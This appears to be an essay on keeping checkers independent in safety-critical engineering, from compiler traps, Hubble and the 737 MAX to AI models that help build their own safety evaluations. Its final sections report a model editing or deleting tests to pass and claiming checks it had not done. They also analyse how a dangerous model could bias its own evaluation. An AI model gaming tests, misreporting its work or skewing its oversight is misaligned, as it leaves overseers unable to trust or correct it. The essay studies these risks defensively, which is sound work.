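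People can read every line of a program's source code and still miss a trap in the program that runs. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, explained how a compiler could hide such a trap. A compiler translates human-readable source code into the machine code that a computer runs.

Thompson's attacker changes the compiler in two ways. When the compiler compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password. When it compiles its own source code, it adds both changes again. The attacker compiles this altered compiler once and then deletes the changes from the source. Anyone who then reads the source finds nothing wrong, but any new compiler they build from it with the existing compiler contains both changes.

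David A. Wheeler, a computer scientist and not the Wheeler who runs the testing firm, developed a way out called diverse double-compiling, which he published in 2005 and extended in 2009. It needs a second compiler. Let $A$ be the suspect compiler's machine code, $s$ its source code and $T$ the second compiler, and write $X(s)$ for the machine code that compiler $X$ produces from $s$. The engineer compiles the source twice:

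$$A_1 = T(s), \qquad A_2 = A_1(s).$$

$A_1$ will usually differ from $A$, because $T$ translates in its own way. But if $A$ faithfully implements its source, the two behave alike and should produce bit-for-bit identical results when they compile that source. The engineer compares $A_2$ with $A$, which its makers should have produced by having the compiler compile itself. If $A$ contains a trap that isn't in the source, $A_2$ won't contain it, and the comparison will show a difference.

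The method needs a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input. More importantly, it assumes that $T$ doesn't contain the same trap. $T$ can be slow and have bugs, as long as it compiles this source correctly.

For compilers, that assumption is usually plausible. A trap has to recognise one particular program, so an attacker would have had to plant it in both compilers. But two AI models can share a blind spot without any attacker. Their outputs also can't be compared as exactly, because two models can write different programs that are both correct. Trail of Bits points out that compilers are meant to preserve a program's meaning, while language models don't guarantee this.

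Wheeler's method shows only that the machine code matches the source. If the attacker leaves the secret password in the source, $A_2$ and $A$ will still match, so someone has to read the source, just as someone has to read the pump's specification.

### Where the checking ends

The chain of checkers can end with one small enough for people to inspect. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) lists this as one of three ways to justify trust in a proof kernel, along with checking the proof again in an independent verifier and proving the kernel itself correct. Proving the kernel correct requires another checker, which also has to be trusted. A small checker does not verify the specification or the machine it runs on. The proof about the operating system relied on a mathematical model of the processor, and the project found a bug in that model.

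Measurement can reveal where a model differs from the real machine, and it can also protect people while the tool is in use. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend surrounding AI components with layers of guards, ending in simple ones that engineers can check by conventional means. A guard for the pump could monitor the patient's breathing and stop the drug if the breathing slows. It would not need a definition of an hour, so the clock-hour misreading could not affect it. But the sensor might slip off, or the breathing might slow too late for the guard to prevent harm. The guard also would not protect against dangers that don't affect breathing, such as an infection from the drip.

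Only a person who knows the need can say whether the specification is right. A nurse may not be able to read a formula, but can easily say whether a patient who had 4 mg at 13:55 may have another 4 mg at 14:00. Checking concrete cases seems to work better than asking another model for its opinion. *AfterVibe* (2026) cites a benchmark in which running the specifications caught errors that an AI judge missed. But the nurse can judge only the cases that someone presents, and may never see the one at 14:00 unless a random search or a comparison with another version of the rule has already found it.

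## How safety engineering keeps the checker separate

A check independent of the developer is useful only if the people in charge act on its result. Two instruments showed that the Hubble Space Telescope's main mirror was the wrong shape, but its makers explained both readings away. Neither that failure nor the Boeing 737 MAX crashes involved AI, but both show how a developer can end up certifying its own mistake.

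### The mirror that matched its template

NASA launched Hubble in April 1990 and found within two months that it could not focus properly. The specification required 70% of a star's light to fall within a circle 0.1 arcseconds in radius (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), but the actual radius was 0.7. According to NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990), the 2.4-metre mirror was too flat away from its centre, and the error was ten times the tolerance.

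The manufacturer, Perkin-Elmer, had polished the mirror in repeated cycles of testing and correction. A spherical mirror is easy to test, but this one had a slightly different curve, so the opticians tested it through a null corrector, a set of lenses or mirrors that makes a correctly shaped mirror look spherical. Perkin-Elmer designed a new null corrector from two small mirrors and a lens, and used it both to guide the polishing and to verify the finished surface. Any error in the corrector would misshape the mirror, and the mirror would still pass the final test.

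The lens was 1.3 mm out of place, in an instrument whose spacings had to be right to a hundredth of a millimetre. Technicians had set the spacing by reflecting light off the end of a metal rod. The investigators thought the light had most likely reflected off a cap on the rod instead, where some non-reflecting coating had broken away. The screws that positioned the lens then couldn't move it far enough, and the technicians inserted spacers instead of asking why. The polishers matched the mirror to the faulty template more closely than the contract required.

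Two other instruments gave a different result. The mirror's error was about 0.4 wavelengths of light, the same unit the table uses for accuracy.

| Instrument | What it tested | Accuracy | What it showed | Perkin-Elmer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New null corrector | The mirror | 0.01 (claimed) | No error | Accepted it |
| Older type of null corrector, made of lenses | The mirror | 0.02 | An error | Blamed the instrument |
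| Inverse null corrector, which imitates a perfect mirror | The new null corrector | 0.14 | An error | Blamed the instrument |

Perkin-Elmer's engineers called the new instrument "certified" and the other two "uncertified". They never defined the terms, and the investigators found no record that anyone had certified the new instrument. Lew Allen, who led the investigation, told the Los Angeles Times (1990) that senior staff had blamed the contrary data on faulty test equipment.

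The engineers had a reason for this, since an instrument accurate to 0.14 cannot confirm that a mirror is right to 0.01. But it can easily detect an error of 0.4. They should also have given more weight to the pattern of readings. A single fault in the new instrument would explain all of them. If that instrument was right, both of the others had to be wrong in ways that happened to suggest the same kind of error.

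Some technical staff were deeply concerned, but their concerns never got past the head of their division. Quality inspectors reported to the project's manager and could not enter the locked area where technicians assembled the instrument. They were not experts in optics, and most of the test procedures gave no criteria for a correct result. NASA had paid Eastman Kodak to make a second mirror with entirely different methods, but nobody used it to check the first.

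### The 737 MAX and its maker's assumptions

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people. On both flights a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. In response, software called MCAS repeatedly moved the stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. In its review, the FAA (2022) listed the reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue.

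Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigators, describes the assessment. Boeing rated the hazard "major", two steps below "catastrophic", on the assumption that pilots would readily notice the movement, counter it at once without exceptional skill, and follow a memorised procedure if it continued. Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other countries' or regions' aviation authorities, puts a figure on this. Boeing assumed a correct response within four seconds, in which time the stabilizer would move

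$$0.27 \text{ degrees per second} \times 4 \text{ seconds} \approx 1.1 \text{ degrees}.$$

On the accident flights the first movements lasted nine or ten seconds, which at that rate is about two and a half degrees.

Boeing tested the assumption in a flight simulator, but the engineers moved the stabilizer directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor. The test pilots therefore felt the nose drop, but they did not face the shaking control column or the warnings of conflicting airspeed and altitude readings that the real crews did. On the first flight that crashed, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The simulator test had the same weakness as the clock-hour pump's test, because its designers based the emergency on the analysis they were checking.

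Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds, then decided in March 2016 to extend it to low speeds. Pilots repeated the simulator assessment, and the rating stayed at "major". The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not consistently updated its safety assessments or adequately reviewed its assumptions as the design changed.

### Outside review that depended on the insider

The FAA lets qualified employees of manufacturers approve parts of a design on its behalf. This is common around the world, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review doesn't object to it. Delegation gives a regulator access to expertise, and even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged. For the Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA delegated a high proportion of the approvals, and its own engineers sometimes had limited knowledge of key technical matters. The agency knew too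 little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. There were also signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.

According to AIN (2020), which summarises a report by the Department of Transportation's Inspector General, Boeing did not submit certification documents about the increase in MCAS's power. The FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers said they didn't. *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports the Inspector General's explanation that the FAA relies on the manufacturer to point out which changes are significant. Insurance Journal (2020) adds that the lower hazard rating spared Boeing some of the more complex assessments, so Boeing's judgement helped determine how closely anyone examined MCAS.

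Better communication might not have been enough, because some of Boeing's assumptions were consistent with the FAA's own guidance. The guidance on reaction times went back at least to 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly, and the review team found no studies to support it. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer to react, even to events they expected. An FAA engineer with every document and no pressure from Boeing could still have applied the official figure and approved the rating.

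Department of Transportation OIG (2021), the Inspector General's final report on the certification, concluded that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the delegation arrangements did not make Boeing's reviewers independent enough. Two of the report's 14 recommendations were still open in June 2026. According to HSToday, the FAA itself made the decisions on the design changes when it approved the aircraft's return to service in November 2020.

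### Three kinds of independence

IEEE 1012, the main standard for verification and validation, divides independence into three parts.

Technical independence means that the checkers are people who did not develop the product and who form their own understanding of the problem. They use their own test tools where they can. If they have to share a tool with the developer, such as a compiler, they first test it for errors that could hide faults in the product.

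Managerial independence means the checkers belong to a separate organisation. They decide what to examine and how, and they report problems without asking the developer's permission. Hubble's quality inspectors lacked this independence, since they answered to the project they were inspecting and could not enter the room they most needed to inspect.

Financial independence means that someone other than the developer controls the checkers' budget. Otherwise, a developer who is running late can save money by ending the checks early. To cut costs when the polishing of Hubble's mirror ended, managers abandoned the final review of the data and reassigned the team.

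NASA has run an independent verification and validation (IV&V) programme for its software since 1993. The agency pays for it centrally, so a project manager can't cut it. Its analysts ask whether the software will do what it should, whether it will avoid doing what it should not, and how it will respond when conditions go wrong. The requirements are likely to cover only the first question fully, so the analysts have to understand the mission as well as the documents.

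### How much separation, and when

Full independence is expensive, so most standards require more of it as the possible harm increases. IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, has four safety integrity levels, with 4 the most demanding. Its minimum requirements for the person or body that assesses the system's design are roughly these:

| Level | Who may assess it |
|---|---|
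| 1 | An independent person |
| 2 | An independent person, or an independent department if the design is new or complex |
| 3 | An independent department, or an independent organisation if the design is new or complex |
| 4 | An independent organisation |

AI-written safety software is new to most companies that would use it, so an assessor could reasonably argue for the stricter option at levels 2 and 3.

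ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, defines three degrees of separation for a reviewer: a different person, a person from a different team who reports to a different manager, and a person from a department with separate management, resources and authority over release. For most documents, the required separation rises with the safety level. But the review of the hazard analysis needs the greatest separation whatever level the analysis assigns, which makes sense because the analysis sets the level for everything else. If an AI's hazard analysis rates a dangerous event too low, it also relaxes the rules for checking the AI's code and tests. An independent review of the hazard analysis is the obvious way to prevent this.

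In civil aviation, DO-178C lists objectives for software and marks those that someone other than the developer must verify.

| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | To be met with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |

A "catastrophic" rating can therefore require up to 25 more independent checks than a "major" one. MCAS shared a computer with other functions, so we can't infer from its own rating which checks its code received. Where DO-178C requires independence, the person who writes the code for a piece of detailed design must not also write the tests for it, a rule that bears directly on AI.

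### Two sessions of one model

These rules define a checker as a person, department or organisation. A session of an AI model is none of these, and it can't hold a job title, refuse to sign or answer for a mistake. Two sessions therefore don't count as two parties under any of the standards above. A future edition might change the definition, so it also matters whether two sessions would be independent in practice.

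A fresh session that has not seen the code has a little technical independence. A model from another company might have more, though correlated errors between models limit how much.

Sessions do worse on management, unless someone takes deliberate care. The developer usually writes the reviewer's instructions, chooses the files it sees and decides what to do with its objections. The developer can also run it again. Suppose a fresh session objects to a faulty pump 60% of the time. A single review lets the fault through 40% of the time. If the developer may run the review up to three times and keep the first approval, and the runs vary independently, the fault gets through with probability

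$$1 - 0.6^3 \approx 78\%.$$

Someone outside the development team should run the review and keep every result. That person should also control the budget, because a developer who pays for the reviewer's computing time can choose a cheaper model or a shorter review.

A company could also satisfy the rules without an independent check. One engineer might ask a model for the code, and another in a different department might ask the same model for the tests. Two people would have signed, but if neither had worked out the dose limit themselves, the code and the tests would still effectively have the same author. The Joint Authorities Technical Review warns, in another context, that complying with every regulation does not necessarily ensure safety. An assessor can test whether the engineers worked out the limit themselves by asking each of them separately what "an hour" means.

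### An AI as a qualified tool

DO-178C also lets a tool do the work of an independent human checker, so a developer can treat the AI as a tool rather than as a party. The developer then needs tool qualification, which is evidence that people can trust the tool's output without checking it again. DO-330 defines the evidence required at each of five levels, with level 1 the strictest.

| What the tool does | Level for the most critical software (A) | Level for software at level C |
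|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the product, such as code | 1 | 3 |
| Checks the product, and its result lets the developer drop other steps too | 4 | 5 |
| Checks the product | 5 | 5 |

A tool needs qualification only if nobody verifies its output. A developer could therefore use an unqualified AI to write flight software, as long as the code went through every check that human-written code would get. The AI would need qualification if its output or approval replaced one of those checks.

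Checking tools face lighter requirements, presumably because a checker that misses a fault does harm only if a separate error put the fault there. If the same model writes and checks the code, one misreading can cause both errors, and the lighter requirements no longer seem justified. A similar problem arises under the tool rules in ISO 26262, which require less evidence for a tool when later steps are likely to catch its errors. A company might classify its coding AI as low-risk because tests follow, and then have the same AI write the tests.

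Qualification applies to one version of a tool, in one configuration and for a stated use. Each time the tool changes, the developer has to work out what the change affects and repeat the relevant parts of the qualification. DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, accepted only tools that always gave the same output for the same input. A company can keep a model fixed if it holds its own copy, but with a hosted model it depends on the provider to keep the old version available.

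The strictest levels would be very hard for a language model to meet, even if it never changed. They call for evidence about how the developers built the tool, including how its requirements trace through the design to the code. Nobody can trace a requirement to particular numbers in a neural network.

The less strict levels focus on whether the tool does its stated job, which a company can test. As with trials, to claim that the model misses fewer than one planted fault in 100, the company would have to plant about 300 faults and the model would have to catch them all. The company could automate this test and rerun it on each new version within about a day. The faults would have to be realistic and secret, and include misreadings as well as slips. Judging by the published experiments, no model today would pass such a test on hard faults.

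*The Competence Shadow* raises a deeper objection to tool qualification, which checks whether a tool's output is correct. A safety analysis often has no single correct answer, and five experienced engineers would draw five different fault trees for the same system. Qualification also doesn't cover how a tool's draft affects the people who read it. The paper therefore proposes qualifying the whole workflow, including who works first and who sees what. This seems right for hazard analysis, though a workflow is harder to test than a tool, and nobody has yet shown how to do it.

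### What new guidance covers

Most recent guidance covers AI inside a product, such as a neural network that recognises pedestrians, rather than AI that helps engineers build the product. Examples are ISO/PAS 8800, published for road vehicles in December 2024, and the proposals on trustworthy AI that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency released for comment in November 2025.

ISO/IEC TS 22440, a companion to IEC 61508, comes closer. Ladkin wrote in July 2025 that experts were drafting it to explain how critical systems may use neural networks that are "encapsulated", or enclosed within other safeguards, and that it was much more detailed than an earlier technical report on the subject. According to *The Competence Shadow*, an annex to the first part of TS 22440 covers how to qualify AI tools, but not how those tools affect the people who use them.

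Medical rules matter most for the pump. In its 2002 general guidance on software validation, the FDA calls self-validation extremely difficult and prefers an independent evaluation, particularly where the risk is high. It suggests that smaller firms use staff who took no part in the design but know enough to judge it. ISO 13485, which the FDA adopted as the basis of its quality rules in February 2026, requires companies to validate software used in their quality systems before first use and, as appropriate, after changes.

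The FDA also has a scheme for AI in medical devices that could be adapted for AI tools. A manufacturer describes in advance which changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what the effects could be. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A pump company could write a similar plan for its checking model, with the 300 planted faults as the test. If a replacement missed more faults than the plan allowed, the company would not use it.

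### Cost, delay and outsiders who know less

The usual objection to independent checks is cost, and a full test of the assembled Hubble telescope would have cost about as much as the whole optical assembly. But the investigators concluded that a much cruder test could have found an error of this size. Perkin-Elmer had considered and rejected some simple tests, and the two instruments that gave contrary results had already shown the error at no extra cost. The managers had compared a perfect test with no test. For an AI-written tool, the equivalent crude test is to have a person work out a few dozen cases by hand.

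AI may also free up some of the money for separate checking. *The Competence Shadow* mentions vendors and consultants who promise to cut the effort of certification by 60% to 80%. Even if the true saving is far smaller, a company could spend part of it on this checking. The danger is that managers will treat the checking itself as work to cut.

The objection that independent review causes delay is harder to answer. Most reviews find nothing dramatic, so projects accept many delays to prevent one disaster. But disasters also cause long delays. The 737 MAX stayed out of service in the United States for 20 months, and when the Hubble investigators reported in 1990, the Los Angeles Times wrote that NASA hoped to correct the flaw in the summer of 1993. Checkers can also save time by starting early, for example by writing tests from the requirement while the AI writes the code.

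The strongest of these objections is that outsiders know the system less well, and both inquiries support it. Hubble's inspectors could not recognise a bad optical result, and some FAA engineers did not know enough about the 737 MAX. Separation can even make this ignorance worse. Perkin-Elmer's optical division worked behind a locked door, and the scientists who had designed the instruments never learned how the division was using them. The investigators thought the division would probably not have discounted the contrary readings if the designer of the null correctors had followed how they were used.

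Neither inquiry recommended less independence. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA employ enough experienced specialists, and that manufacturers have a safety group that is separate from the designers and has authority to influence the design. In other words, the checker should be an expert with access to everything and no obligation to the developer. Such people are scarce. An AI system could help by explaining the design to an outsider, provided the outsider had first written down what the tool must do.

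Adding a second group to check the work can also make the first group less careful. NASA's managers at times relied on quality inspectors to confirm that the test procedures were adequate, while the inspectors mostly confirmed that the engineers had approved them. Each group could believe that the other had assessed the procedures. Writing down who is responsible for what reduces that risk.

### Who does what on the pump project

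Suppose a company wants an AI system to write the software for the infusion pump, with its limit of 4 mg in any 60 minutes. The table gives one reasonable division of the work. The last column lists what each person or model must not see until they have finished and saved their own work.

| Who | What they produce | What they must not see first |
|---|---|---|
| A pharmacist and a nurse from a hospital | The need in plain words, and 30 worked cases | Any AI restatement of the limit |
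| A requirements engineer | The written requirement | Nothing withheld, except 20 of the 30 cases |
| AI model A, run by the development team | The code and its own tests | The same 20 cases, and the test engineer's tests |
| A safety analyst from another department | A hazard analysis that starts from harm to patients | Model A's design and any AI list of hazards |
| A test engineer from another department, with model B from another company | Tests and general rules for dosing | The code, and model A's tests |
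| A laboratory technician | A record of the drug delivered into a beaker | The pump's own log |
| An assessor from an outside organisation | Permission to use the pump, or a refusal | Nothing withheld |

Once the checkers have committed to their own expectations, they have free access to information about the product. Model A doesn't see those expectations, because it could then write code to fit the hidden cases.

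The work then goes as follows.

1. The pharmacist and the nurse write their cases before anyone drafts the requirement. One case gives a patient 4 mg at 13:55 and has the pump refuse another 4 mg at 14:00. They also have to decide about 14:55, when the first dose is exactly 60 minutes old. The company's safety department keeps 20 of the cases sealed.
2. The requirements engineer writes the rule and checks it against the ten open cases. The pharmacist reads the result and signs it.
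3. Model A writes the code and tests while the safety analyst and the test engineer work separately. The safety analyst saves a list of hazards, then asks model B for gaps, giving it only the description of the pump and its surroundings.
4. The test engineer runs all the tests and the sealed cases, and records every disagreement. Nobody may edit a test to make it pass.
5. The pharmacist, and not the developers or either model, settles any disagreement about what the limit means. The engineers then correct every document that used the wrong meaning.
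6. The technician runs the finished pump into the beaker and someone from the safety department compares the weights with the limit.
7. The assessor receives the whole record, including failed runs and rejected hazards, and can talk to anyone involved.

If model A adopts the clock-hour rule, the sealed case at 14:00 will contradict model A's own test, so the test engineer can find the problem without noticing anything subtle. The safety analyst, who starts from how patients could be harmed, has a separate chance to find it.

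When a sealed case exposes a fault, model A will probably learn about the case during the repair. The test engineer should then move that case to the open set and ask the pharmacist for a new one. The engineer can also describe the failure by the requirement it broke ("the pump allowed more than 4 mg within 60 minutes") and withhold the exact times.

The safety department reports to the head of the company, pays for the checks, and can stop a release. When the provider replaces model B with a new version, the department repeats the planted-fault test before using it. A new version of model A needs no qualification because the checks cover whatever code it writes, but every change to the code goes through the checks again.

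For a rough idea of the gain, suppose there is a 5% chance that model A has misread the limit, and that the sealed cases and the test engineer's tests together catch four misreadings in five. If the pump passes, the chance falls to

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.2}{0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.2} \approx 1\%.$$

If the safety analyst independently catches four in five of the rest, it falls to about 0.2%. The true figure is probably between the two, because everyone relies on the same description of the pump. That is still far above one in a billion, so the pump also needs a guard such as the breathing monitor.

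In a company with only a few employees, the developer could also be the requirements engineer, and one colleague could do both the hazard analysis and the tests. The company should keep the pharmacist's sealed cases however much it cuts elsewhere, because they come from outside the company and take perhaps a day of one person's time.

The arrangement doesn't protect against a mistake that everyone inherits, as Boeing and the FAA both inherited the figure for pilots' reactions. Every person in the table accepts that 4 mg is a safe limit. A patient who arrives from surgery may already have opioids in their body, and the pump counts only what it has delivered. If neither the pharmacist nor the nurse thinks of that patient, the pump will meet the requirement, pass the tests and deliver the specified amount into the beaker, even though that dose could stop the patient's breathing.

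## AI models that help produce their own safety evidence

In the plan for the pump, the company kept model A away from the cases that would test it. AI developers need a similar separation. The tests, grading systems and reports they use to decide whether to release a new AI model are also a safety-critical tool. If this tool has a fault, a company could release a dangerous model that appears safe. AI models now help build and run much of the tool, sometimes including the model being tested.

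Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety document that accompanies the model, discloses that staff used the model extensively to debug the infrastructure for its own evaluations, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, could influence the system that measures it through such work. It also warns that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

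Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes AI help with several other kinds of evidence. The table combines the two cards. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 are other Claude models.

| Evidence | What AI models did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation code for Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 debugged it and analysed results | Wrote and reviewed the capability report, and decided on the release |
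| Records of Opus 5's training | Tools built on Opus 4.8 summarised about 1.5 million episodes; Claude models read about 400 in full | Read the summaries and checked noteworthy claims |
| Behavioural audit of Opus 5 | Other Claude models ran about 3,200 test sessions, and Mythos 5 scored them | Wrote most of the 1,600 or so scenarios |
| Draft alignment assessment of Opus 5 | Mythos 5 compared it with internal discussions | Revised the draft and decided what to publish |

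Experts at Anthropic also read hundreds of transcripts themselves.

Mythos 5 gave Opus 5 better scores than it gave itself on most measures of alignment, so simple favouritism towards its own work can't explain the result. An earlier Anthropic test, summarised in hugobowne's *Section 4b*, found that two recent Claude models raised their scores by less than 0.2 points out of 10 when told that Claude had written a transcript. Shared blind spots are harder to rule out. If Claude models tend not to regard some behaviour as a problem, the model running the session may not probe for it and the model scoring the session may not mark it down. The handwritten scenarios partly protect against this.

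Claude models also rate how much Claude contributes to research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research in August, up from under 1% in February. The post noted that Anthropic's own models had made the ratings. A lenient rater could inflate the figures for both months, but leniency is less likely to explain the whole rise unless the rater changed or Claude began describing its own work more generously. Staff who did the work could check a sample of the ratings.

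### Scale and speed

The developers' best reason for using models is the amount of material to review. At five minutes each, reading all 1.5 million training episodes would take a person 125,000 hours, or more than 60 years of full-time work. Without AI, Anthropic could read only a tiny sample and would probably miss rare behaviour.

Speed is another reason. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, and that the company sees this as an example of Amdahl's law. If checking by people takes a fraction $f$ of a project's time, and AI makes everything else $s$ times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

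$$\frac{1}{f + (1-f)/s}.$$

With $f = 0.2$ and $s = 10$, the project goes about 3.6 times faster. The speedup cannot exceed 5 times, however fast the AI gets, unless the checking speeds up too. As AI gets better at everything else, a company gains more by handing over the checks as well.

Scale is a stronger reason than speed for using AI models to help produce their own safety evidence, because a company can postpone a release but can't hire people to read for 60 years. Even so, a large automated search is limited by how well it can recognise what it is meant to find.

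In 2026, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search for misuse after discovering that its filters against help with biological weapons had not covered conversations on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarises the account in the company's August risk report. The gap lasted 11 months and involved about 50,000 people. The model screened every message that people had sent and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the models. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

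Using Sonnet 5 to flag exchanges is sensible, since nobody could have read all 133 million. But reading the flagged transcripts shows only how many were false alarms. To estimate how many real cases Sonnet 5 would miss, the company could plant realistic examples among the messages and count how many the model flagged. Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts would help much less, because real cases are probably too rare to turn up in a sample small enough for people to read.

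### What an AI reviewer found in the drafts

Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to many of its internal discussion channels and asked it whether the draft assessment of Opus 5 misrepresented or left out anything important. Mythos 5 judged the draft honest but said it did not discuss how Opus 5 behaves when directing other AI agents. Internal reports suggested that Opus 5 can pass on those agents' claims without verifying them. Mythos 5 also said the draft understated how often Opus 5 withdrew confident claims. Anthropic revised the draft and published the review.

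Mythos 5 also reviewed the August risk report, in 24 minutes. According to The Next Web, it began by stating its conflict of interest as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It then criticised one section as more reassuring than the full record supported. The section relied on a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, but that mechanism had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Mythos 5 also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the incidents most informative about alignment. Anthropic published the report anyway, calling the criticisms fair and saying that, with more time, it would have been worthwhile to address some of them in more detail.

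These reviews are good evidence that a model from the same family can find real omissions, but they also show the limits of such a review. Mythos 5 compared a document with what people in the company already knew. Anthropic's first risk report, in February, had a different kind of omission. It did not consider the feedback platforms as a source of risk, so it did not mention that the filters were off there. A reviewer comparing that report with internal discussions would have found little evidence of the omission if nobody was discussing the platforms. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low", and says the discovery makes other unknown problems of this kind more likely.

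Missing a source of risk is a failure of hazard analysis. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) found that leading developers' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but described no systematic method for finding hazards. He proposes STPA, whose second step is to diagram who and what can issue commands. A diagram of who can use Anthropic's models, and which filters apply to each group, might well have included the contractors. Mylius cites a pilot of STPA at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in the system they studied. Finding those defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

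Mylius also argues that a systematic method would let language models do more of the analysis and reduce the burden on experts, which is plausible for the later steps. But as the experiments by Tetteh and colleagues showed, software that requires an entry for every command on a model's list can still miss a command that the list omits. The people who run each part of the company would still need to draw the diagram, or at least check it against what they actually run.

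### Honest mistakes and a preference for passing

The argument about the clock-hour pump applies to AI evaluations even when nobody cheats, and it assumes nothing about what a model wants. Suppose a company wants to know whether its model is honest about failed work. An AI system writes the grader and takes "honest" to mean "makes no false statements", so a model that doesn't mention a failure gets full marks. If another AI system with the same understanding summarises the results, it reports that the model is honest. As with the pump, people who know what the company meant should mark a sample of transcripts before they see the AI's grades.

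A dangerous model that can influence its own safety evaluation may skew the results so that it passes. The results are then least reliable when the model is dangerous, which is the case the evaluation is meant to detect. An honest checker also makes mistakes, but they are unrelated to whether the model is dangerous.

Let $c$ be the chance that the tests catch a dangerous model that leaves them alone, and $q$ the chance that a dangerous model both can and does bias the results in its favour. Then

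$$P(\text{pass if dangerous}) = q + (1-q)(1-c).$$

For illustration, suppose a company initially sees a 1% chance that a model is unsafe, a safe model always passes, and $c$ is 0.8.

| Chance that a dangerous model biases the results ($q$) | Doubt left after a pass |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20% |
| 10% | 0.28% |
| 50% | 0.60% |
| 100% | 1% |

Better tests raise $c$, but they make no difference in the last row. Planted faults don't help much here either, because they measure how often a checker makes honest mistakes, and a checker might behave differently when it has a stake in the outcome.

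Anthropic thought the risk from Opus 4.6's work on its own evaluations was small because it considered models trained by its current methods unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals, and because it found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is partly circular, since some of the evidence for it may have come through tools that the model had helped to fix. But the company also drew on outside testers, everyday use by staff, and methods that examine a model's internal activity.

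Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 handles this better. It separately claims that the model could not undermine its alignment assessment. This claim is about $q$ and doesn't assume that the model is aligned. One ground for it is the model's unreliability on complex tasks, but that ground will weaken as models improve. In Anthropic's tests five months later, Opus 5 exceeded the top human thresholds on all but two of a set of AI research tasks.

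The evidence on current models' goals is mixed. The review of Opus 5's training found no clear sign of unexpected, coherent goals, and monitoring of its use inside the company found no case of deliberate underperformance in an evaluation. But the review did find some instances in which the model tried to produce what it thought the grader would reward instead of doing the task, or edited or deleted tests in order to pass. It also sometimes claimed to have checked things it hadn't. This is a preference for passing, though apparently only on individual tasks and not as part of a larger plan. Even this modest preference is a good reason not to let a model edit the tests used to evaluate it.

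The remedies also differ. Guarding against honest mistakes mainly requires a checker with different knowledge, which may be another model. Guarding against a preference for passing depends more on who can change the test code, who keeps the failed runs and who can stop the release, which are questions of managerial independence. In February, an internal team at Anthropic that had not written the capability report criticised it, and then the chief executive and the officer responsible for the company's safety policy made the decision. These roles were partly separate, but everyone involved worked for the developer.

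### Automated researchers and their scores

AI models have also begun to work on alignment, so a developer may one day offer their success as evidence that a new model is safe. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes how agents built on Opus 4.8 invented ways of training small open models to avoid ten failings, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken belief or stating something the model knows to be false. Two of the three authors work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme.

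Teams of five agents worked on each failing for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour and submitted it to a separate evaluation program. For each benchmark $b$, the program calculated the share of the possible improvement that the model had achieved:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{\text{optimum}_b - \text{baseline}_b}.$$

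The overall score was the geometric mean of three to five such figures. A method that scored 0.6 on two benchmarks and zero on a third would have an ordinary average of 0.4 but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent could not score well by ignoring a benchmark. The program also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

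Several of the precautions resemble those in the pump plan. The agents knew the names of the benchmarks but never saw the test questions. The operating system blocked their access to the data of another benchmark, which they did not know about. Each agent also had to describe its method in writing before it saw any result, and could not change the description afterwards.

The methods passed the main checks. On the hidden benchmark, the best-scoring method for each of the ten failings beat the untrained model. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size. In Petri, an automated audit that stages difficult conversations, they did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison. The Petri results are the least affected by selection, because Chen and colleagues used the hidden benchmark, not Petri, to choose which methods to test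 further.

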